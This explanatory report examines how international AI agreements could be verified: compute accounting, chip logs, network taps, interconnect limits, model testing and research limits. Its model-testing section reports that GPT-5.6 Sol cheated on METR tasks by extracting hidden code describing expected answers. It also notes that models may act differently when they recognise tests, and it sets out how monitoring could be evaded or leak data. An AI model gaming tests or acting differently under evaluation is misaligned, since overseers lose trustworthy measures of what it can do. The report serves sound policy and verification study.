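If inspectors return to the tunnels at Isfahan, they can still measure whatever uranium is there. A training run on AI chips leaves much less evidence. When it ends, the chips are free for other work, and the finished model is a file that its owner can copy, move or delete. To verify a run, inspectors would have to observe it as it happened or have a record of it that nobody could alter later.

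Governments do not yet have such records. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, but regulators rely on the developers to report the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom lacked an independent technical way to check reported compute.

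### Four things to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to divide the task. The working paper, written for RAND, an American research institute, draws on 18 interviews with experts. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

Companies would declare which large groups of chips, or clusters, they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check four things:

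1. The declared work happened as described. If a company claims that a cluster spent March answering customers' questions, inspectors check that it did.
2. The declared work follows the rules. A company might honestly declare a training run that the agreement forbids.
3. The known clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden cluster, or many small ones that add up to a large one.

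As with nuclear material, inspectors can check what a declaration contains more easily than they can find what it leaves out. A government that wants to cheat also needs to defeat only one of the four checks, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check succeeds.

A government might also do half of a forbidden project at a known site and half at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting each check's limit at half the overall limit.

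### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could carry out all four checks without the other layers.

| Layer | How it works | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips keep a signed log of their work | Very secure chips, and perhaps the replacement of existing ones | Flaws in the hardware, and suppliers that one side does not trust |
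| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips or in and out of a data center | Taps that both sides accept, and a trusted cluster to analyse the data | Work that does not cross a tapped link, and encrypted data without a key |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help to estimate how much work chips did | Up to one sensor per chip, and a trusted cluster to re-run samples of declared work | A margin of error in which some work could go unnoticed |
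| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Legal protection and regular contact with inspectors | Small, loyal teams |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Agreed limits on the questions | Staff who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies that are good enough | Findings that other countries cannot easily check |

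A log kept by the chip would give inspectors the most complete record. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software, could stop the owner from switching the log off. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that they keep secret from each other, and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined.

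These features have a mixed security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related technology. Software updates usually can't fix a hardware flaw, so the owner might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use, and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. One of these is a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough data centers to have the new chips. H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's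 own software.

Taps and sensors are easier to add to existing data centers, and both sides can choose simple designs that are easier to secure. But these devices only take measurements from outside the chips, so inspectors have to infer what the chips did. If chips drew more power than the declared work required, for example, they might have been doing something else as well. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. The operators in those tests were not trying to disguise what their chips were doing, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

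The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, because they need little new technology. Large AI projects involve many possible witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a secret project could use a much smaller, carefully vetted team, and AI systems that write software may reduce the number of people needed.

If whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and were independent of each other, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. But a small team whose members trusted each other might defeat all three at once, so the real figure would be lower.

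Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every means of evasion they identified. This is a reason to fund the research, but it is weak evidence that the layers would work, since developers have not built many of the technologies and nobody has seriously tried to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until there is much more progress.

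### A retrofit design, step by step

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how some of these parts might fit together in an existing data center. The design relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from data. Like the commitments in the warhead-tracking prototype, a hash fixes the contents of a record without revealing them.

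Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot.

1. The question and the answer travel through an optical fibre between the AI chips and the outside world. A network tap on the fibre calculates hashes of everything that passes.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
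3. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce them, and writes a record of what the chips were doing.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a small trusted cluster, which is inside the data center but cut off from every outside network.
5. The trusted cluster contains at least three sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one that a third party trusts. Each set checks the data against the hashes, runs the model again on the customer's question and compares the answer with the recorded one. It then checks whether the work followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
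6. If the computers agree, the cluster releases a verdict. When the sample passes, the inspectors learn only that. When it fails, they also learn which hashes belong to the suspicious data.

An operator that cannot supply data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the computers disagree with each other, the cluster releases nothing and the two sides investigate.

With several sets of computers, the two sides do not need a chip they both trust. Designers of information barriers for warheads have struggled to build such a chip. The two sides still have to trust the fibre splitters and one-way optical links, but these contain no computer chips, and inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope. Guards, cameras and random inspections would have to ensure that nobody bypassed the splitters.

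Re-running a model exactly is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The operator would therefore have to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya reports reproducing the rounding exactly for one small model, using software that was not yet efficient.

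A mismatch might also have an innocent cause, such as a software bug or a hardware fault. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At that rate, a data center with 200,000 chips would have about 96 hardware failures a day. Inspectors could not treat every mismatch as cheating, but an operator that could blame any mismatch on a fault could cheat with little risk. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but leaves the details open.

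### How many samples, and at what cost

If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a random sample of 3,000 records from a data center all pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. The number of samples does not depend on the size of the data center, so checking a larger one adds little work. Nuclear inspectors apply the same reasoning to a store of containers, but the calculation here is simplified for a very large number of items.

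As in the nuclear case, the result covers only what is on the list, so it excludes work that never crossed a tapped link. It also assumes that a re-run would always expose a false record. 0.1% of the records may not represent 0.1% of the compute, because some tasks take far more calculation than others.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system, so these are design targets. In the draft, Cankaya also considers replacing the trusted cluster with zero-knowledge proofs, which the operator would calculate on its own chips. In one published test, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove that a fairly small language model had processed one text correctly. From this result, Cankaya estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. After a day without failures,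 inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. The operator would need about ten times as many chips to produce the same number of proofs for a model 100 times larger.

The tap itself is closer to existing technology, because stock exchanges and armed forces already copy and record network traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a version for all of a data center's traffic. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. They had run only a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much.

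Their tap is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of secret work out of the data center unnoticed, though it would not directly stop the work itself. The main gap is in the model's answers, because rounding differences can leave small variations that a re-run cannot fully check. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a large cluster at full capacity could use these variations to send out 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact re-runs would close most of this gap, so the scheme depends heavily on solving the rounding problem.

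### Limits on the connections between chips

A simpler method limits how fast data can move between groups of chips, regardless of what the data contain. These interconnect limits are meant to prevent large training runs while still allowing the use of finished models.

In large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and learn from different data. They have to combine what they have learned after every step, and a step may take only seconds. When the same chips answer questions, each group can work alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that each group training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would send and receive about 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips using the model to answer questions would need about 1.4 megabytes a second, almost 200,000 times less.

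They tested the idea on two connected machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between the machines during different kinds of work.

| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000–3,000 megabytes a second |
| Training designed to communicate less | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes a second |
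| Answering text requests | About 0.01 megabytes a second |

A limit of one megabyte a second separated training from use in all of these tests. In the low-communication run, the machines combined their results only once every 500 steps. This reduced the total data exchanged from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts of data sent each time were still far above the limit. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need an exception for that.

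Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company could install software like theirs with a few weeks of engineering work and no new hardware. But their software runs on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". A government that distrusted the operator would need separate hardware. They report that Amodo, an engineering company, built a prototype in 2026 that uses dedicated network processors to limit traffic, and that Amodo and another group, Ulyssean, have built prototype network taps.

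The experiment is good evidence for a large difference between ordinary training and ordinary use, but it used only four chips, far fewer than a commercial data center has. The right limit would also depend on the equipment. The paper estimates that the group of 72 chips would need more than one megabyte a second just to answer questions. A higher limit would leave more room for training methods that require less communication, and these methods are still improving.

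The limit would also miss training that fits inside one group of chips. It might not stop reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, because most of that work is running the model. And it cannot distinguish one running model from another. It could therefore support a ban on very large conventional training runs, but not a rule that only approved models may operate.

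### An accounting example

Inspectors could also compare the total computation the chips performed with the computation the operator can explain. This resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material, but inspectors would count computing operations instead of kilograms.

Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so these achieve only 40% of their maximum on average, a share that engineers call utilization. Together they do

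100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, that comes to roughly 10^26 operations. Suppose the operator can explain 95% of them, for example with declared training runs and customers' requests that inspectors have sampled and re-run. The other 5% could be a secret training run, or it could be repeated work, failed jobs or measurement error.

The table shows how soon the unexplained work would add up to a large training run if all of it served one project.

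| Unexplained share | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1% | 29 days | 289 days |
| 0.1% | 289 days | 8 years |

If an agreement used the EU's figure of 10^25 as its limit, inspectors who closed the accounts every month would notice the 5% gap before it could hide a run that large. If the limit were 10^24, the gap could hide a run that large in the first week, more than three weeks before the accounts closed. Inspectors would then have to explain about 99% of the work or check much more often.

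Inspectors would struggle to do this with power meters alone. If the chips' real utilization were 42% instead of 40%, they would do 5% more work than the inspectors expected. An error of two percentage points could hide the secret run, or make an honest operator look guilty. Inspectors could combine the meters with taps and re-runs, or look for patterns in the unexplained work. Unexplained work on the same connected chips every night would be more suspicious than small amounts scattered across the building.

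No international limit exists, so the thresholds in domestic rules only indicate the scale that governments have considered important. A US executive order, in force from 2023 until January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations a second and had fast internal connections. The data center in the example is exactly at that speed. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run a reporting system, but not that the reports would be accurate if companies wanted to deceive governments.

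Some proposals for international agreements would build compute limits into the hardware. Ansari describes one by Ramiah and colleagues, the "Global Compute Pause Button", in which chips would stop automatically after a set number of operations. Inspectors would depend less on accounting, but the proposal needs secure on-chip meters, which nobody has built yet.

### Hidden data centers

Even perfect accounts of the known data centers would miss chips that a government had kept off the list. At the speed in the example, about 1,000 chips could do 10^24 operations in a month, and about 10,000 could do 10^25. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped almost 4 million data-center chips in 2023.

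Inspectors could look for missing chips by tracking chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. Suppose a register lists 4 million chips, and a government has secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 3,000 chips chosen at random, they have about a 53% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. To reach 95%, they would have to ask for about 12,000, which would take many visits but is a small fraction of the register. The owners could not present a chip they no longer had unless they could fake its identity.

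The register would have to start with chips that companies have already sold, some of which have been resold several times. It would also leave out any chips that a factory made in secret. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, which would make production easier to watch, but Ansari warns that this concentration may not last. By the estimates above, more countries might be able to make their own advanced chips before a treaty that relied on new hardware was ready.

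Other searches look for signs of a data center, such as its electricity use, heat that infrared cameras can detect, and sales of specialised equipment that suppliers might remember. These signs help most with very large sites. The training run for BLOOM, a language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Satellites probably could not distinguish a site using that much power from an ordinary industrial building. A government could also divide its chips among several small sites or rent chips in a country outside the agreement.

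Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to stronger methods. A whistleblower could reveal a hidden cluster of any size, and building and running more secret sites generally takes more people. The chance that one of them would come forward depends on the country, and nobody can calculate it from a register of chips.

The problem would grow over time, because faster chips and better algorithms would let a government do the same with a smaller hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or ability. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against abilities that will later spread.

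### What the monitoring could reveal

Even a government that complied might object to this equipment. The same cluster might serve customers, run scientific research and analyse intelligence for the armed forces. Daley explains that inspectors who measured its chips, connections and workload could learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites supported national security work. They could also learn how a leading laboratory organises its training, one of its most valuable commercial secrets.

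The locations of data centers are sensitive too, since an enemy could use them to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite this danger. Iran, however, has recently withheld the location of its new enrichment plant, so whether a government is willing to share locations probably depends on whether it expects an attack.

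Even a series of simple verdicts could reveal information about a laboratory's work. If an operator had to report every large training run, the dates alone would show how often a laboratory began a new model. A rival could combine these dates with satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipments of equipment. It could also keep the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

Daley's answer is a requirement he calls "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they were not supposed to see would not be enough. Daley regards it as conjecture that monitoring of AI chips can meet this standard against a hostile state.

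The methods differ in how much information they expose. An interconnect limit requires information only about the amount and speed of traffic, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that this might reveal something about the models. Taps and re-runs can support many more rules, but the trusted cluster must process customers' messages and, for some checks, the model itself. Cankaya's design meets part of Daley's requirement because the operator sees a copy of everything that leaves. It also delays and re-sends the signals so that the inspectors' equipment can't hide a message in the timing.

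The inspectors' equipment could still leak information by deliberately producing faults, each of which could pass one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults. With a limit of ten a day, the equipment could leak at most 3,650 bits a year, or less than half a kilobyte. That is far too little to steal a one-terabyte model, but a single bit could show whether a particular ministry was a customer. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits could matter.

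Daley describes recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He considers the method useful but does not think it proves that a whole monitoring system would be safe from a state that could repeat its questions and combine the answers with its own intelligence. He wants future tests to include both tactics.

Better protection of secrets might not make an agreement easier to reach. If a government restricts the data it shares, inspectors are less sure that it is complying, and politicians on the other side may demand more access. More access then makes the first government more afraid of spying. Daley thinks tests of leakage could slow this cycle but not end it.

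## Testing what an AI model can do

Even if inspectors could account for every operation in every data center, they would know how much compute went into each model but not what it could do. Governments use compute as a proxy for ability, though it becomes a less accurate one every year, because chips are easier to count than ability is to measure and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

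### Why a limit on compute is not a limit on ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. If their methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained within a limit of 10^25 operations can match one that would have needed 3 × 10^25 a year earlier. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, argues that governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

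Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1 to 300 times, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The survey's own estimate is "several times per year". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16 to 60 times, based on newer models and including the improvements that developers make after the main training run.

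One calculation shows why the range is so wide. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, and related it to training compute:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this formula, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/k), which is about 6 when k is 0.168. But Ho and colleagues had to estimate k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Using one family alone would give a factor of about 4, and using another alone would give about 20.

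The same figures suggest that a freeze on training compute would have slowed progress by a little under half. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3. The effect could be larger, because researchers also need compute to find better methods.

The table shows how three of these rates would affect an agreement with a limit of 10^25. The last column uses the chip speed from the accounting example in the previous section, where about 10,000 chips could reach 10^25 in a month.

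| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the limit permits after one year, in today's terms | Limit needed after two years to hold ability constant | Chips that could reach the lower limit in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 1,100 |
| 6 times | 6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | About 270 |
| 60 times | 6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3 |

The figure of three chips is probably too low. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for runs of 10^16 operations the gain could be as little as 20-fold. A rate measured on large training runs may therefore not apply to a handful of chips. Even at the lowest rate in the table, a government could hide the necessary cluster much more easily after two years.

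A limit on the training run also does not cover what developers add afterwards. They can train the finished model further, give it tools, or let it reason for longer before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the extra reasoning can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. With the same software around it, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at a low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the highest, scores that a count of training operations would not have predicted. A higher setting did not always raise the score, which was 35.2% with reasoning set to "none".

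### Proving which model inspectors tested

Inspectors could instead test the models directly. They would have to confirm that they were testing the model the developer actually uses, that the test ran as agreed, and that the score showed what the model could do (Scher and Thiergart 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

The simplest way to confirm the model's identity would be to give the inspectors its weights, but then their government would have the model. The inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who saw them in advance could train the model to give whichever answers suited the developer.

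Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that protects both secrets. It uses Confidential Computing, one of the chip features described in the previous section, and works roughly like this:

1. The chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded, so both sides can check that it is running the agreed program and nothing else.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the inspector sends in the encrypted test. Only the sealed part of the machine can decrypt them.
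3. The machine runs the test and publishes the overall score, together with hashes of the model and the test.
4. When the developer later puts the model into service, another sealed machine checks that its hash matches the published one. It then signs each answer, so users can confirm that the answer came from the tested model.

The prototype worked, but slowly and only on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Schnabl and colleagues expect purpose-built chips to reduce the extra cost to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the sealed machine, so an inspector would have received an authentic score for a slightly weaker model. The compressed version got 51.4% of the questions right on a general knowledge test, against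 58.9% for the full model on the ordinary chip.

Both sides also have to trust the company that made the hardware. They could run the test on several manufacturers' machines, and each side could believe the results from the machines it trusted, but then a flaw in any machine could leak the weights.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes another method, based on spot checks. The developer publishes a hash of its model and, while answering questions, keeps a record of about one kilobyte per token. An auditor asks a question like any other customer, then reveals who they are after receiving the answer and demands proof that it came from the hashed model. The developer cannot use a different model just for auditors, because it learns which customers are auditors only after answering them.

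Changing a single number in a model's weights completely changes their hash, so inspectors cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the developer made a trivial correction or swapped in a new model. Developers often change models between outside testing and release, so Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of every change, which could show that one model is a slightly altered version of another.

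They consider these problems nearly solved in theory for simple tests, but doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a determined government. Practice lags behind theory. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that a test keeping both the model and the questions secret had so far been run only on a small language model, and that the technique would have to become much more efficient to work on the most advanced models. These engineering problems are difficult, but researchers know what a solution would look like.

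### One model, several scores

A sealed machine could certify either of the two scores that ARC Prize obtained for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages what it remembers.

The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness used features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. ARC Prize considers the standard harness fairer for comparing companies because it treats every model alike. An inspector who wanted to know the most that Astra could do would need the second harness, which also cost less, at about $19,000 for the best run instead of $26,000.

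OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored surprisingly badly on the benchmark. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI turned on the two settings.

OpenAI investigated because it wanted a higher score. Under an agreement that restricted capable models, a developer would want a lower score and would have no reason to tell inspectors about settings they had overlooked. Inspectors could look for better settings themselves, or train the model further to bring out hidden skills. But this would require much more access to the model than asking a fixed list of questions, which would put more of the developer's secrets at risk.

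Inspectors also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts.

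| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is sensible when testing whether a model can write software, but finding a hidden answer may be exactly the skill inspectors are looking for when they test whether it can break into computers.

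Even an undisputed time horizon would be hard to use in a treaty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that allowed one tenfold increase would permit very different amounts of progress depending on where a country started.

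Scores can also make a model look better than it is. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real work. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Naam's objection matters a lot if an agreement concerns a model's ability to conduct research, but less if it concerns a narrow skill that a computer can check, such as finding flaws in software.

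Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which can make a score too high or too low (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). The abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.

### What a failed test can prove

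Unlike inspectors under a nuclear test ban, inspectors of AI models can find out how well a model works by running it thousands of times. If the model completes a dangerous task without already having the answer, they know it can do that task.

Failure is much weaker evidence. If a model's true success rate at a task were 1%, it would fail 300 attempts in a row only about 5% of the time. Inspectors who saw 300 straight failures could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%, but only with the harness, tools and instructions they used. A different harness could give a very different result, as in the game where Sol went from at most one level to six.

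Physical limits on weapons help inspectors rule out some capabilities. A state cannot build a uranium bomb without enough uranium, so inspectors who account for its uranium can work out the most it could have built. No comparable limit applies to what a given set of model weights can do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) states that putting an upper bound on a model's abilities is not currently feasible.

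Weights are also harder to account for than nuclear material, because copying a model leaves the original in place and the inspectors' records still balance. A government that deleted a dangerous model in front of inspectors would prove only that one copy was gone. Inspectors would have to stop copies from leaving by keeping the weights in a closely monitored data center. Scher doubts that AI companies' current security could stop a well-resourced government from stealing the weights.

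### Limits on research

Because better methods make limits on compute less effective, some proposals would restrict the research that produces those methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher helped to write, would ban some research that helps make general models more capable but allow narrow, beneficial AI. In his 2026 paper, Scher leaves open exactly which research should be illegal and asks how governments could check that nobody was doing it.

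An idea for improving an AI model leaves few physical traces, and testing it often takes little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

The most valuable ideas may be easier to detect. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch to the transformer design that modern language models use. If future progress also depends on a few ideas that work only at scale, a secret project would eventually need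 a large cluster, which inspectors could look for.

Scher lists 28 measures and sorts them by what they target. Five of them, including all three in the last row, would discourage or delay violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Measures | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Someone has to talk or leave a trail |
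| Known developers | 12 | Resident auditors, AI systems that review code, advance registration of research plans | They miss research done elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, scans of what models write | They cover only monitored chips |
| The spread of knowledge | 3 | Protection of weights, algorithms and data | It buys time but gives no lasting assurance |

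Several of these measures have precedents. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear power plants have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978.

Reviewing the code for large training runs is one of the most promising measures. A secret team might develop a better method on a small hidden cluster and then want to use it on a large one. If inspectors monitored all the large clusters, they could notice a method that nobody had declared. An AI system could do the review and report only whether the code broke the rules. Inspectors would then have to be sure that nobody could fool the system and that it received all the code.

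A secret project is also vulnerable because it needs skilled people. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, which is few enough to monitor. He also guesses that a credible ban would cut the effort put into such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Automation could remove much of this advantage. Once models can do the research themselves, a government needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, not researchers who might report the project to inspectors.

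Scher considers hidden data centers the hardest problem and is unsure how well limits on research could work. He also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. That risk is larger than in most arms inspections because inspectors would monitor what people write and think about rather than a stock of material.

### Tests as warnings

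Scher's list includes testing models for unexplained improvements. If an agreement had frozen compute and research, a sudden rise in scores would suggest that someone was breaking it. He thinks such a result could justify further investigation but not prove a violation.

Ho and colleagues provide some evidence of how well such an alarm might work. In simulated data, their method noticed a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has secretly accelerated, and that the method would notice 90% of real accelerations (the second figure is invented). After an alarm, the chance of a real acceleration is

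(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 21%

That is enough to justify asking questions, but not imposing sanctions. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 2%, which is more informative. Both results depend on seeing the country's best models, which a cheating government would try to withhold.

A study at Anthropic shows that access to unreleased models can change an estimate of AI progress. METR worked there from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was sure that faster growth in compute was not the cause, so a limit on the growth of compute would not have caught the speed-up. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from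 1.3 to 3. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and a rival government probably would not.

Companies already act on uncertain results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and two related models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so OpenAI added safeguards. METR had no reliable estimate of Sol's time horizon, but it used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not close to fully automating AI research. A warning threshold needs less precision than a ban because a false alarm leads to extra precautions rather than an accusation.

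Governments could allow for poor measurements by setting the threshold low. Suppose they want to act before a model can complete a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours, and set the warning at 10 hours. All three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are above 10 hours, so governments would have acted whichever way METR scored the cheating. (The confidence interval for the lowest estimate does extend down to 5 hours.)

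But they would not know how long they had left. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model with a time horizon of 11.3 hours would reach 160 hours in about 15 months, and one at 71 hours would reach it in less than five months. A model at 270 hours would already have passed 160.

Choosing the threshold is also a political decision. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified score does not show that the rule addresses the danger governments had in mind. Once a threshold has consequences, developers have a reason to stay just below it. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing test results with how a country uses AI in its economy, because a very capable model doing a lot of useful work would be hard to hide. But they expect two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, to be difficult to see from outside.

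## What refusing inspection would mean in an AI agreement

If outsiders cannot measure a country's AI, its government might try to benefit by refusing inspectors and leaving rivals unsure what its unreleased models can do. In Baliga and Sjöström's nuclear model, such secrecy benefits a state only if a rival is able to attack and would be tempted to do so whether it knew the state was weak or knew it was strong. The hidden capability must also help the state if the attack comes. Applying these conditions to AI is an inference, although writers on AI have argued about several of them.

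### Whether deterrence by doubt fits AI

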